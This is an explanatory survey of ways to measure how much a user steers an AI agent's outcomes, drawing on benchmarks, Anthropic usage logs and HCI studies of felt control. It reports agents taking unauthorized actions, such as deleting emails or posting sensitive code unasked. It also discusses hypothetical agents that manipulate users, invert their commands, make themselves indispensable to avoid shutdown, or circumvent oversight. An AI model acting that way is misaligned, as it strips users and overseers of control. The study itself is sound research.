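# Measuring how much a user steers the outcomes of an AI agent's work

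## What it means to steer an agent's work

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, moving files, sending messages and booking travel. People give agents whole jobs and don't see much of the work. Effective control is the degree to which the person who made the request can bring about the outcome they want, including by correcting or stopping the agent. Researchers in several fields have ways to quantify effective control or something close to it, but the results can conflict because the methods measure different things.

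The terms "principal" and "agent" come from law. The principal, here the user, is the person on whose behalf the agent works. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which describes a principal who agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf "and subject to the principal's control". Control is part of what makes someone an agent in law, but a user's control over a software agent has to be measured.

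Agents in real products often have more than one principal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, names three kinds: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. An airline may instruct its customer-service agent never to discuss the weather, and the agent should then decline even when a passenger asks. This gives the airline more control over the agent and the passenger less. Any measure of control must therefore specify whose control it measures, and here it is the user's.

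The outcome is the state of the world that the agent leaves behind, not its individual steps or its closing report. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find out why some code will not compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent publishes sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. The report is accurate, but the outcome includes a public post that the user never asked for. An unrequested change like this, made while doing what the principal did ask for, is a side effect.

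### Capability, alignment, autonomy and satisfaction

An agent that cannot book flights gives its user no control over them, so an agent's capability limits how much control a user can have. But a capable agent can still do things its user did not authorize. Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks, each with an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions outside what the user authorized. They ran four models at two settings of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents completed the task in 6,327 runs, and 19.1% of those, about 1,200, included an unauthorized action. These runs are better evidence that capability and user control can differ than the paper's other finding, that completion rates and rates of overstepping were uncorrelated across the 24 configurations.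 The lack of correlation is limited evidence because three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks, so completion rates varied little.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) make the related argument that agent benchmarks in general mix up how intelligent a system is with how far it acts on its own. They would measure how far it acts on its own separately, by how rigid its preferences are, how far it proceeds without oversight and how persistently it keeps to a goal. They report no experiments, and their three dimensions describe the agent, whereas control describes what a particular person can do with it.

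Alignment is harder to distinguish from control, because an aligned agent pursues what its user wants, and getting what one wants feels like being in charge. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show the difference with a chatbot that may or may not shut down on request. The chatbot could first manipulate the person and then do the opposite of whatever they ask, yet still work out what they value and shut down whenever those values call for it. It would be aligned with the person on shutdown even though it disobeys their instructions.

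They test for control by considering what would happen if the person changed their mind. Suppose the person comes to care only that the chatbot obeys. The manipulate-and-invert policy then gives the person an expected utility of −1, whereas shutting down would have given 0. Such an agent would do well on any measure that compares results with the person's wishes, but only until those wishes changed.

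In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a decision separate from capability, and illustrate this with an agent whose model and tools stay the same and which is always asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises documents when asked. Two levels up, the agent writes the plan, does the reading and asks the user for preferences and feedback. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks.

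Autonomy is granted, rather than control lost, when the principal knows about it and can take it back. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate in these terms, as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorization and can revoke. On this view, delegation transfers authority, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds responsibility and accountability to what is transferred. If two users each approve nothing all afternoon, their session records could be identical even though one chose this arrangement and can end it with a single instruction, while the other never noticed that the agent had stopped asking.

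Satisfaction is the easiest of the four to collect and probably the most misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could distort the user's picture of reality or in which the user handed over moral judgments or value-laden decisions. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly taken on false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. Users seem to mark down the failures they notice. The data come from chats with one company's product and from people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different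 answer. Users have even fewer chances to notice failures in an agent's work, but that is an inference from the setting and has not been shown with these data.

### Control of one agent, cooperation among several

A person can do badly even when their own agent acts exactly as they want. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalize this in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The agents pursue one set of payoffs, while another set describes what the same combinations of actions are worth to the principals. The paper distinguishes control, which is between a principal and their own agent, from cooperation, which is among the agents.

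Control has two components. Individual alignment compares the preferences of a principal and their agent:

IA = 1 − ½ · m(û − u)

Here û and u are the utilities of the principal and the agent, rescaled so that only the preferences count, and m measures the distance between them. IA is 1 when the preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite. With two outcomes, a principal who prefers the first might have rescaled utilities of (0.71, −0.71), and an agent with the opposite preferences (−0.71, 0.71). The straight-line distance between these is 2, so IA is 0. The other component, individual capability, is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the attainable utility that the agent fails to get for itself, given what the other agents do.

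In their running example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but if both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The autobahn gives a car a higher payoff whether the other takes the beachfront (6 against 0) or the autobahn (3 against 2). So both take the autobahn and receive 3 each, although splitting up would have brought an average of 4. If the passengers' payoffs match those of their cars, both components of control equal 1, but each passenger still receives 3.

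The gap can be far larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with only one stable result, the principals lose almost the entire difference between the best and worst conceivable welfare, even with perfect control of every agent. They also prove that the two components of control and the two corresponding components of cooperation can occur in any combination.

A poor result is therefore weak evidence of lost control when other people's agents are working on the same roads, markets or calendars. But the model assumes that principals delegate completely and then do nothing, so it leaves out correcting or stopping an agent, which are both part of effective control.

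### Four questions about one piece of work

An instruction's counterfactual influence is how much the outcome would have differed if the instruction had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Researchers in causal inference have the tools to measure it.

Whether a person steers an agent's work depends partly on whether they could have obtained a different outcome. An agent may deliver what someone asked for even though it would have delivered the same thing to anybody. Checking this means considering requests the person never made, which connects it to work on empowerment, a measure of how many outcomes someone can reliably bring about.

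How much a person steers an agent's work depends partly on whether they could have stopped the agent or undone what it did. Carey and Everitt treat stopping as a problem in causal modelling. Interface designers addressed stopping and undoing much earlier. Ben Shneiderman's eight golden rules of interface design, from 1985, include easy reversal of actions and support for the user's sense of being in charge.

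Research on whether people foresee an outcome, and on how much control they feel they have, comes mostly from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The field has no settled vocabulary for control. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022. Some dealt with the experience of causing an outcome, some with material influence on a situation, and some with whether outcomes fit a person's values. The papers often used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably for all of these, and few defined either term. A questionnaire about "control" may therefore measure how much control people feel they have, even if readers think it measures their actual influence.

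The answers may differ. One person may foresee exactly what an agent will do but be unable to change it, while another may be able to undo everything the agent did but not know there is anything to undo.

### How control erodes

Erosion of control is a fall in effective control, for the same people and tasks, from one agent version or period of use to the next. The people and tasks must stay the same because users who begin to hand over harder jobs may get the outcomes they want less often, even if no agent has become harder to steer. Autonomy that the principal knowingly grants and can withdraw does not count as erosion.

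One way a user can lose control over the outcome is for the agent to override them. Zhang and colleagues open with a user who asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and whose agent archives and deletes some of them on its own. Agents in their benchmark overstepped in 19.2% of all runs. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures in the situation led to overstepping in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions planted in the environment. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of the others, but consultation may not be the cause, because agents chose when to ask. These rates all describe one generation of models. Showing that user control is eroding would require running the same tasks on successive versions.

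People can also lose control because they stop checking the agent's work, or because the agent influences what they ask for. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent AI-drafted messages to partners and relatives and then wrote that "it wasn't me". Signs of such regretted or inauthentic action appeared in 0.018% of 1.5 million conversations, which the researchers regard as a lower bound. In conversations that users rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common from late 2024 to late 2025. The people who left ratings may have changed, so this trend does not meet the condition of comparing the same people on the same tasks. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish "passive" loss of control, where people delegate until oversight becomes impractical, from the "active" kind,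 where systems circumvent oversight.

An agent's effects on the world can remain after it stops. It may stop as soon as its user tells it to, but by then it may have sent a contract, emptied a folder or started a process that other people now depend on. Carey and Everitt mention a system in charge of an electricity network, which could be dangerous to simply switch off.

Their formal conditions for control of shutdown match the three routes loosely:

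- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down, with probability 1, if the person requests it.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse for them than shutting it down.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down never leaves the person with negative expected utility.

Without caution, an agent could obey every command and still secure its position by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent meets all three conditions, its user's expected utility is at least zero, which they treat as neutral. Vigilance depends as much on the user as on the agent, so whether the same agent is under control may vary from user to user.

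### Entropy, mutual information and intervention

Some measures of control rest on three ideas from probability theory, and a coin is enough to explain them.

*Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. Flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten are easier to guess, so its entropy is lower, at 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

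*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a friend calls out the result, wrongly one time in ten. The calls are heads half the time, so their entropy is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the coin still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the call, so the mutual information between coin and call is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If the friend always called the opposite, the mutual information would be 1 bit, because the call would still reveal the coin perfectly. Mutual information therefore doesn't measure whether the calls relate to the coin in the way anyone wanted.

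High mutual information does not establish a cause either, and this is where *intervention* comes in. Let a person and an agent both look at the same fair coin. The person asks for whatever it shows. The agent ignores the request and delivers whatever the coin shows. Requests and deliveries always match, and their mutual information is 1 bit. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. In the version that Carey and Everitt use, a constant replaces the rule that normally produces X, and everything else stays as it was. So have the person ask for heads regardless of the coin. The agent now delivers heads only half the time:

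P(heads delivered | heads requested) = 1

P(heads delivered | do(heads requested)) = 0.5

Making the person ask for tails also leaves the chance of heads at 0.5, so the request has no effect. An agent that knew its user's habits well enough could produce the same pattern, and no one could detect this from a record of ordinary use.

### Two versions of a travel agent

One example can illustrate all the measures. A user wants one of four trips, A, B, C or D, each equally often, and always asks for the trip they want. Nothing else influences both the request and the booking. Each row below gives the probability of each booking for one request.

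Version 1 of the agent usually books the requested trip and sometimes slips:

| Request | Books A | Books B | Books C | Books D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Version 2 never slips. It books B for a user who asks for B, and A for everyone else, because it judges A to be the better trip:

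| Request | Books A | Books B | Books C | Books D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user gets the requested trip 70% of the time with version 1 and 50% of the time with version 2. Version 2 serves them better when they want A or B, but gives them no chance of getting C or D when they want one of those. Whether the user has less control with version 2, and how much less, depends on which of the four questions we use the tables to answer.

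## Reading session records for who decides and who intervenes

The easiest way to look for a user's control is to read the session records that the agent's software already stores. These usually contain the user's messages, approvals and interruptions, and the agent's replies and actions. Reading them takes none of the user's time, so researchers can cover hundreds of thousands of people. The records show what a user did, but effective control also depends on what would have happened if the user had done something else.

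### The role a product gives its user

Before counting anything, a researcher can ask what part the product leaves for the user to play. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the user can affect the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares out the tasks and can take over at any time |
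| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and has an emergency off-switch |

In their example of research on generative AI, the level 4 agent shows the user its plan without asking for comments. It contacts the user again only for things like an access key or approval of the report's format. The level 5 agent delivers a finished report.

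To assign a level, they propose an "assisted evaluation":

1. Choose a success threshold and run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches the threshold, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, add a user who only approves and rejects, then one who also gives feedback, and so on until the agent succeeds.
3. Assign the level that matches the help the agent needed.

This measures the least help an agent needs, not how much influence its user has. A more capable model in the same product may pass the first round, which would move the product to level 5 even if the user can still take over at any time. That fits badly with Feng and colleagues' own view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

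Graders have mostly worked from documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 agents on public information, without testing how they behaved. It placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents were at levels 1 to 2 while a business was designing them, but often at levels 3 to 5 once they were running. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent alone covered levels 2 to 4. Its users type questions and requests for action into the same window, and may not foresee which of them will have consequences. A product's grade is therefore a range, and only the session record can show which role a particular user had.

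A more detailed version of this approach looks for the points in a workflow where a person reviews the agent's output. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, did this for 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform for connecting language models to services such as email and databases. Their program started at each language-model step and followed the connections forward for up to six steps to check whether the model's output could reach an external action, such as sending a message. Only 167 workflows (2.78%) had a human approval step on any such path. Another 41.80% had automated logic on the path, such as a condition or a format check, and 26.52% had neither. The program found no path to an external action in 22.71%, and no traceable model step in the remaining 6.20%.

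The 2.78% figure could be too high or too low. A workflow counted as human-gated if even one of its paths had an approval step. But the program searched for explicit markers such as "wait for approval", so it may have missed approval steps with unusual names. Many public templates are also tutorials or demonstrations, and a template doesn't show what happens when someone runs it.

I think the larger problem is that a user can exercise control in advance. One of the workflows reads invoices, looks for duplicates, compares each invoice with a database and refers only the ambiguous ones to a person. Whoever wrote those rules decided what should happen to the rest. That person has granted the workflow autonomy, as long as they know what the rules do and can change them.

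### Turns, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published set of such counts. Much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests better models were not the only cause. Turn length is a poor measure of control because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn.

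Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Looking at only one of these measures would therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on which one was chosen, about whether users give up control as they gain experience.

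Anthropic interprets the two together as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also have harder tasks, which need more input, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Following the same users over time would help settle this.

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If people are getting better results with less correction, their control has not eroded. However, the two figures don't cover quite the same work, because the success rate includes only the hardest of four task categories. Claude itself also judged which sessions had succeeded.

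Without the success rate, the fall in interventions would be very hard to interpret. Suppose, for simplicity, that every intervention corrects an error:

corrections per session = errors per session × share of errors the user corrects

Going from 5.4 to 3.3 is a fall of 39%. The agent may have made 39% fewer errors, perhaps because users had learned to write better instructions. Or it may have made as many errors as before, while users corrected 39% fewer of them because they trusted it too much or had stopped looking. The log would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know how many errors there were to catch, which they can arrange by planting some.

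Many interruptions aren't corrections. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions give the user a chance to steer, but a count of interruptions leaves them out.

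Researchers don't agree on what counts as an intervention, either. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real sessions with coding agents, uses "pushback" for corrections, rejections and reports of failure, and counts supplying missing information as a correction. The labeling rules in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, include questions that cast doubt on one of the agent's choices but exclude information that the agent could not have had. So a user who tells the agent the name of a private server has pushed back under *SWE-chat*'s definition but not under *SWE-WhatIf*'s.

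A high number of interventions also doesn't mean that they worked. In one session from *SWE-chat*, the user repeatedly corrected an agent that kept changing the wrong animation setting, and the session received a success score of 10 out of 100.

For software that other companies build on Claude, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, single actions such as running a command or sending an email. Claude classified 998,481 of them and found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It judged 0.8% of all calls irreversible, but one job can involve many calls. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds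 of work, which would make the risk lower than this for most jobs and much higher for a few.

### Attributing the decisions

An interruption count gives the same weight to a user who changes the whole plan and one who fixes a typo. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at what was decided in a session, and by whom. The classifier, a Claude model called Sonnet 4.6, works through each transcript as follows:

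1. It lists all the meaningful decisions in the session.
2. It separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.

This gives two numbers per session, each of which is a decision share:

decision share = decisions attributed to the user ÷ all decisions of that kind

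Users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude took more actions per turn when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

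The user's shares of planning and execution decisions should stay separate, because a combined figure would depend on how finely the classifier divides up the work. In a session with 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, a user with the average shares (70% of planning and 20% of execution) would make 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 of the 25 decisions, or 30%. If the classifier grouped the same execution work into 5 decisions, the user would make 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 of 10, or 45%.

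Even within one kind of decision, all decisions count equally. If a user picks a website's colours, fonts and page titles, and the agent decides to keep customers' records on a public server, the user's share of the decisions is 75%.

It is also unclear who decided when the agent proposes and the user accepts. In Anthropic's earlier study, Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). The user chooses, but from a list the agent wrote. A classifier that counts every accepted proposal as the user's decision will give users a high planning share even if they always take the first option.

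A low execution share doesn't necessarily mean that the user lacks control. Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task. A message from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent, and a message from an expert led to about 12. Novice sessions ended in verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, among other things. Users who knew their subject seem to have got more of what they wanted while leaving more of the work to the agent. I put only moderate weight on this because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert.

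The study leaves out runs in which a script sends Claude Code a single prompt, and people may decide least in these sessions. The work also changed over the seven months, as sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total. So a change in the average decision share would not be enough to establish erosion.

### Handing over judgment in chat

The decision share does not measure whether delegation leaves people worse off, and much of it doesn't. Sharma and colleagues tried to identify the kind that does. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Deferring to someone counts only if it has one of these effects.

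Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls what a patient can be prescribed and much of what the patient understands. That control creates the potential for harm even if no harm follows. They rated this potential separately for beliefs, value judgments and actions, as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while handing over many decisions across different areas of life is severe.

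A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest. Where the larger model found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret. It then summarised and grouped the conversations so that researchers could study the patterns without reading private messages.

The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software development.

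The software figure is low partly because the screening step removes purely technical conversations and help with technical tasks counts as "none" on the scale for actions. An agent that overrode its user's choice of database would hardly affect the figure. The method is therefore better suited to studying advice about people's lives than the work most agents do.

In validation, over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because always answering "mild" would pass for every conversation that humans had not rated severe. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.

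### Decisions the user did not know about

A transcript shows only the decisions that left some trace in it. When a request leaves a detail open, the agent fills it in, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents Aporia, a programming assistant that makes these choices explicit. The assistant asks yes-or-no questions about how the software should behave, keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests to check the code against them.

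Fourteen programmers each did two 25-minute tasks on a system for managing conference papers, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code. Both assistants ran on the same model. Participants made 2.99 times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code.

Afterwards, participants described their program's rules from memory, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but the code let them open the paper itself. The programs also followed rules that their owners never mentioned, such as listing reviewers alphabetically. Participants left out an average of 2.57 such rules with Claude Code and 1.71 with Aporia, a difference that could be due to chance.

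Seven participants expressed doubts when they had to describe what they had built with Claude Code. One realised they had not been careful enough when approving the plan. In a session log, that approval would look like a decision by the user.

The study is small, and the researchers chose tasks with many open choices, so the size of the effect may not carry over to something like fixing a bug. They also had to use judgment in dividing participants' messages to Claude Code into decisions. Still, the interface alone could roughly triple decision counts, which is a serious problem for the measure. If a company adds more questions to its product, its users' decision share may go up with no change in the model. Some of the extra decisions may not mean much, since one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions.

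### A model that grades its maker's product

Claude models classified conversations with Claude in both of Anthropic's Claude Code studies and in the disempowerment study. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results, and a model may miss the same things as the agent it is grading. If the agent doesn't mention a choice it made, a related model may also leave that choice off its list of decisions. For the decision study, Anthropic compared its classifiers with automatically recorded data, such as whether any code had changed, and found that the classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions. That agreement doesn't rule out errors the models have in common. People could check the classifications independently, but Anthropic notes that coding sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the standard.

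Public data helps because anyone can run a different classifier on it. *SWE-chat* covered 707 code repositories by September 2026, up from 205 in April, although 68.8% of its sessions still came from Claude Code. Anthropic has also begun to let outsiders study its data. An appendix to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) lists the partners in a pilot as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford.

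### The travel agent's log

Suppose each session with the travel agent involves one planning decision, which trip to take, and four execution decisions: the airline, the seat, the hotel room and the payment method. The user names a trip and leaves the rest to the agent. A classifier given only the conversation will attribute the choice of trip to the user every time. The user's decision share is then 100% for planning and 0% for execution with both versions of the agent.

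A classifier that also sees the bookings could attribute the choice to the agent whenever the booked trip differs from the requested one. The user's planning share would then be 70% with version 1 and 50% with version 2, which equals the chance of getting the requested trip with each version.

The number of interventions depends on how many wrong bookings the user notices. A user who notices all of them will correct version 1 in 30% of sessions and version 2 in 50%. But suppose the user notices all of version 1's slips and only half of version 2's substitutions, perhaps because version 2 presents trip A so confidently. The user then corrects version 2 in 25% of sessions, less often than version 1. If every correction works, the user ends up with the requested trip in 100% of sessions with version 1 and 75% with version 2.

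## Asking people how much control they have

A session record shows what a user asked for, but not whether the result matched what they had in mind. Users can report that themselves, and researchers in human-computer interaction often ask them how much control they feel they have. Psychologists call this feeling a person's sense of agency, a term unrelated to software agents. They measure it with rating scales, or infer it from how people judge the time between an action and its effect.

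### Rating scales

*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire of 13 statements, such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me". People rate their agreement from 1 to 7. One subscale measures feeling in control, and the other measures feeling that things just happen. When 91 people answered again two months later, their scores on the two subscales correlated with their earlier ones at 0.78 and 0.74. That stability is good in a measure of people's general beliefs about themselves, but it makes the scale a poor choice for judging a single session of work with an agent.

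The Sense of Agency Rating Scale is closer to what is needed, because its ten statements concern one specific experience. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues on Embodiment* reproduces a general version, with statements such as "I chose how to respond". The scale comes from research on hypnosis, and one of its two subscales measures effortlessness. People delegate work to save effort, so a high effortlessness score is weak evidence of who determined the result.

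Researchers can also adapt the general scale. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) turned it into six questions about household robots, covering control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. Other questionnaires cover only how predictable a system seems or how responsible people feel for what it did. In the 2025 study, 21 participants read about four robots and rated each on a five-point scale. Felt control was about 0.9 points lower if the robot acted autonomously, but 2.0 points lower if a third party programmed or operated it. People expected to feel more in control of a robot that worked alone on their instructions than of one steered by a remote professional. This fits the distinction between granting autonomy and losing control, although nobody in the study used a robot.

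### Judging the time between an action and its effect

In 2002, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras asked people to press a key whenever they liked, and each press produced a tone. As *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* recounts, people judged the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were. The effect, called intentional binding, did not occur when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move. Many psychologists use it to measure the sense of agency.

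*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure, which uses a clock hand that takes 2.56 seconds to go round:

1. The participant presses a key, with no tone, and reports where the hand was at that moment.
2. The participant hears a tone without pressing anything and reports where the hand was.
3. The participant presses the key and hears the tone that it causes, reporting the time of the press in one set of trials and of the tone in another.

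binding = how much later the press seems + how much earlier the tone seems

If the press seems to happen 20 milliseconds later when it causes a tone, and the tone seems to happen 40 milliseconds earlier, binding is 60 milliseconds. In a quicker method, participants estimate the length of the gap, and binding is the amount by which they underestimate it. This method doesn't show whether the perceived time of the action or the effect has shifted, but it suits complicated tasks better.

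*Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) describes bringing the binding measure into human-computer interaction in 2012. The measure is appealing because participants can't easily give the answer they think the researcher wants. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that direct questions carry this risk. Binding also responds to automation in some settings. Tapal and colleagues cite an aircraft navigation experiment in which it varied with how much manual control people perceived.

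But researchers dispute what binding measures. *To Bind or Not to Bind?* describes evidence that binding comes from believing that one event causes another, whether or not anyone intended it. According to *Mine is Earlier than Yours*, it also occurs when people watch someone else act. *It's Not My Fault* found weaker binding after bad outcomes than after neutral or good ones, so an agent that fails might seem less controllable even if its user had just as much influence. Tapal and colleagues report that studies have consistently found no correlation between binding and people's explicit judgments of their own agency in the same situation.

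*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used both methods on the same people. In its second experiment, 47 players tried to win points by moving a character left or right. In one condition, the player pressed an arrow key, the computer spoke that direction aloud, and the character moved that way. In the other, the player pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random.

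Binding did not differ detectably between the arrow keys and the space bar. With both, it linked the key press to the computer's voice but not to the character's movement. But when asked how far they had caused the movement, players mostly felt in control with the arrow keys and mostly not with the space bar, even when the random move won them points. Asking players directly revealed a difference in counterfactual influence that the timing measure missed. This was an easy test, since anyone could see that the space bar didn't choose a direction, whereas users of real agents often can't see what they control. Binding has a further problem, because the gaps in this experiment lasted well under a second and an agent may work for an hour.

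### Felt control compared with results

Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, gave 20 people two assistants for Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One tried to do the whole task, while the other automated trivial steps and guided the user through the rest. After each task, participants rated whether they felt in control of performing it according to their requirements. With the guided assistant, 18 of the 20 felt more in control in Sheets and 16 did in Figma. Participants also completed more with it, averaging 88.5% of the Sheets tasks instead of 35.0%, and 55.0% of the Figma tasks instead of 20.0%.

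Users' sense of control and their results rose together, but nobody fully completed a task with the automated assistant. It relied on GPT-4 and a set of ready-made functions, and sometimes coloured an entire spreadsheet when the user wanted only certain values coloured. About three quarters of the trial-and-error attempts with it involved undoing its mistakes. The low ratings may therefore reflect the assistant's failures, in which case we can learn little from them about how people would feel about full automation that works.

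*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared two working tools: a spreadsheet agent that started immediately and the same agent in a plan mode. Each of 24 people did one task with each tool. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then wrote a plan, which the user could edit or run only part of. The finished workbooks had similar features. Only two people edited the plan directly and six ran part of it, but 14 praised being able to edit it. Participants generally chose plan mode when asked which tool they could steer better towards their goals, although those doing data analysis were neutral or leaned the other way.

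Kumar and colleagues conclude that controls can be valuable even when nobody uses them, but there are other explanations for the result. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions, so they steered it through their answers rather than with the buttons. They had also watched a demonstration of the plan controls beforehand, and the tutorial for the other mode had no equivalent.

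The form of the question also mattered. When participants described each workbook separately, 19 said the one from plan mode was what they had been aiming for, and 20 said so of the other. Sixteen felt creatively responsible for the plan mode workbook, and 14 for the other. Asking people to choose between two tools can reveal a slight preference that separate ratings don't show. Similar workbooks also don't prove that users had equal control, because plan mode might have made it easier to get something different if anyone had wanted it.

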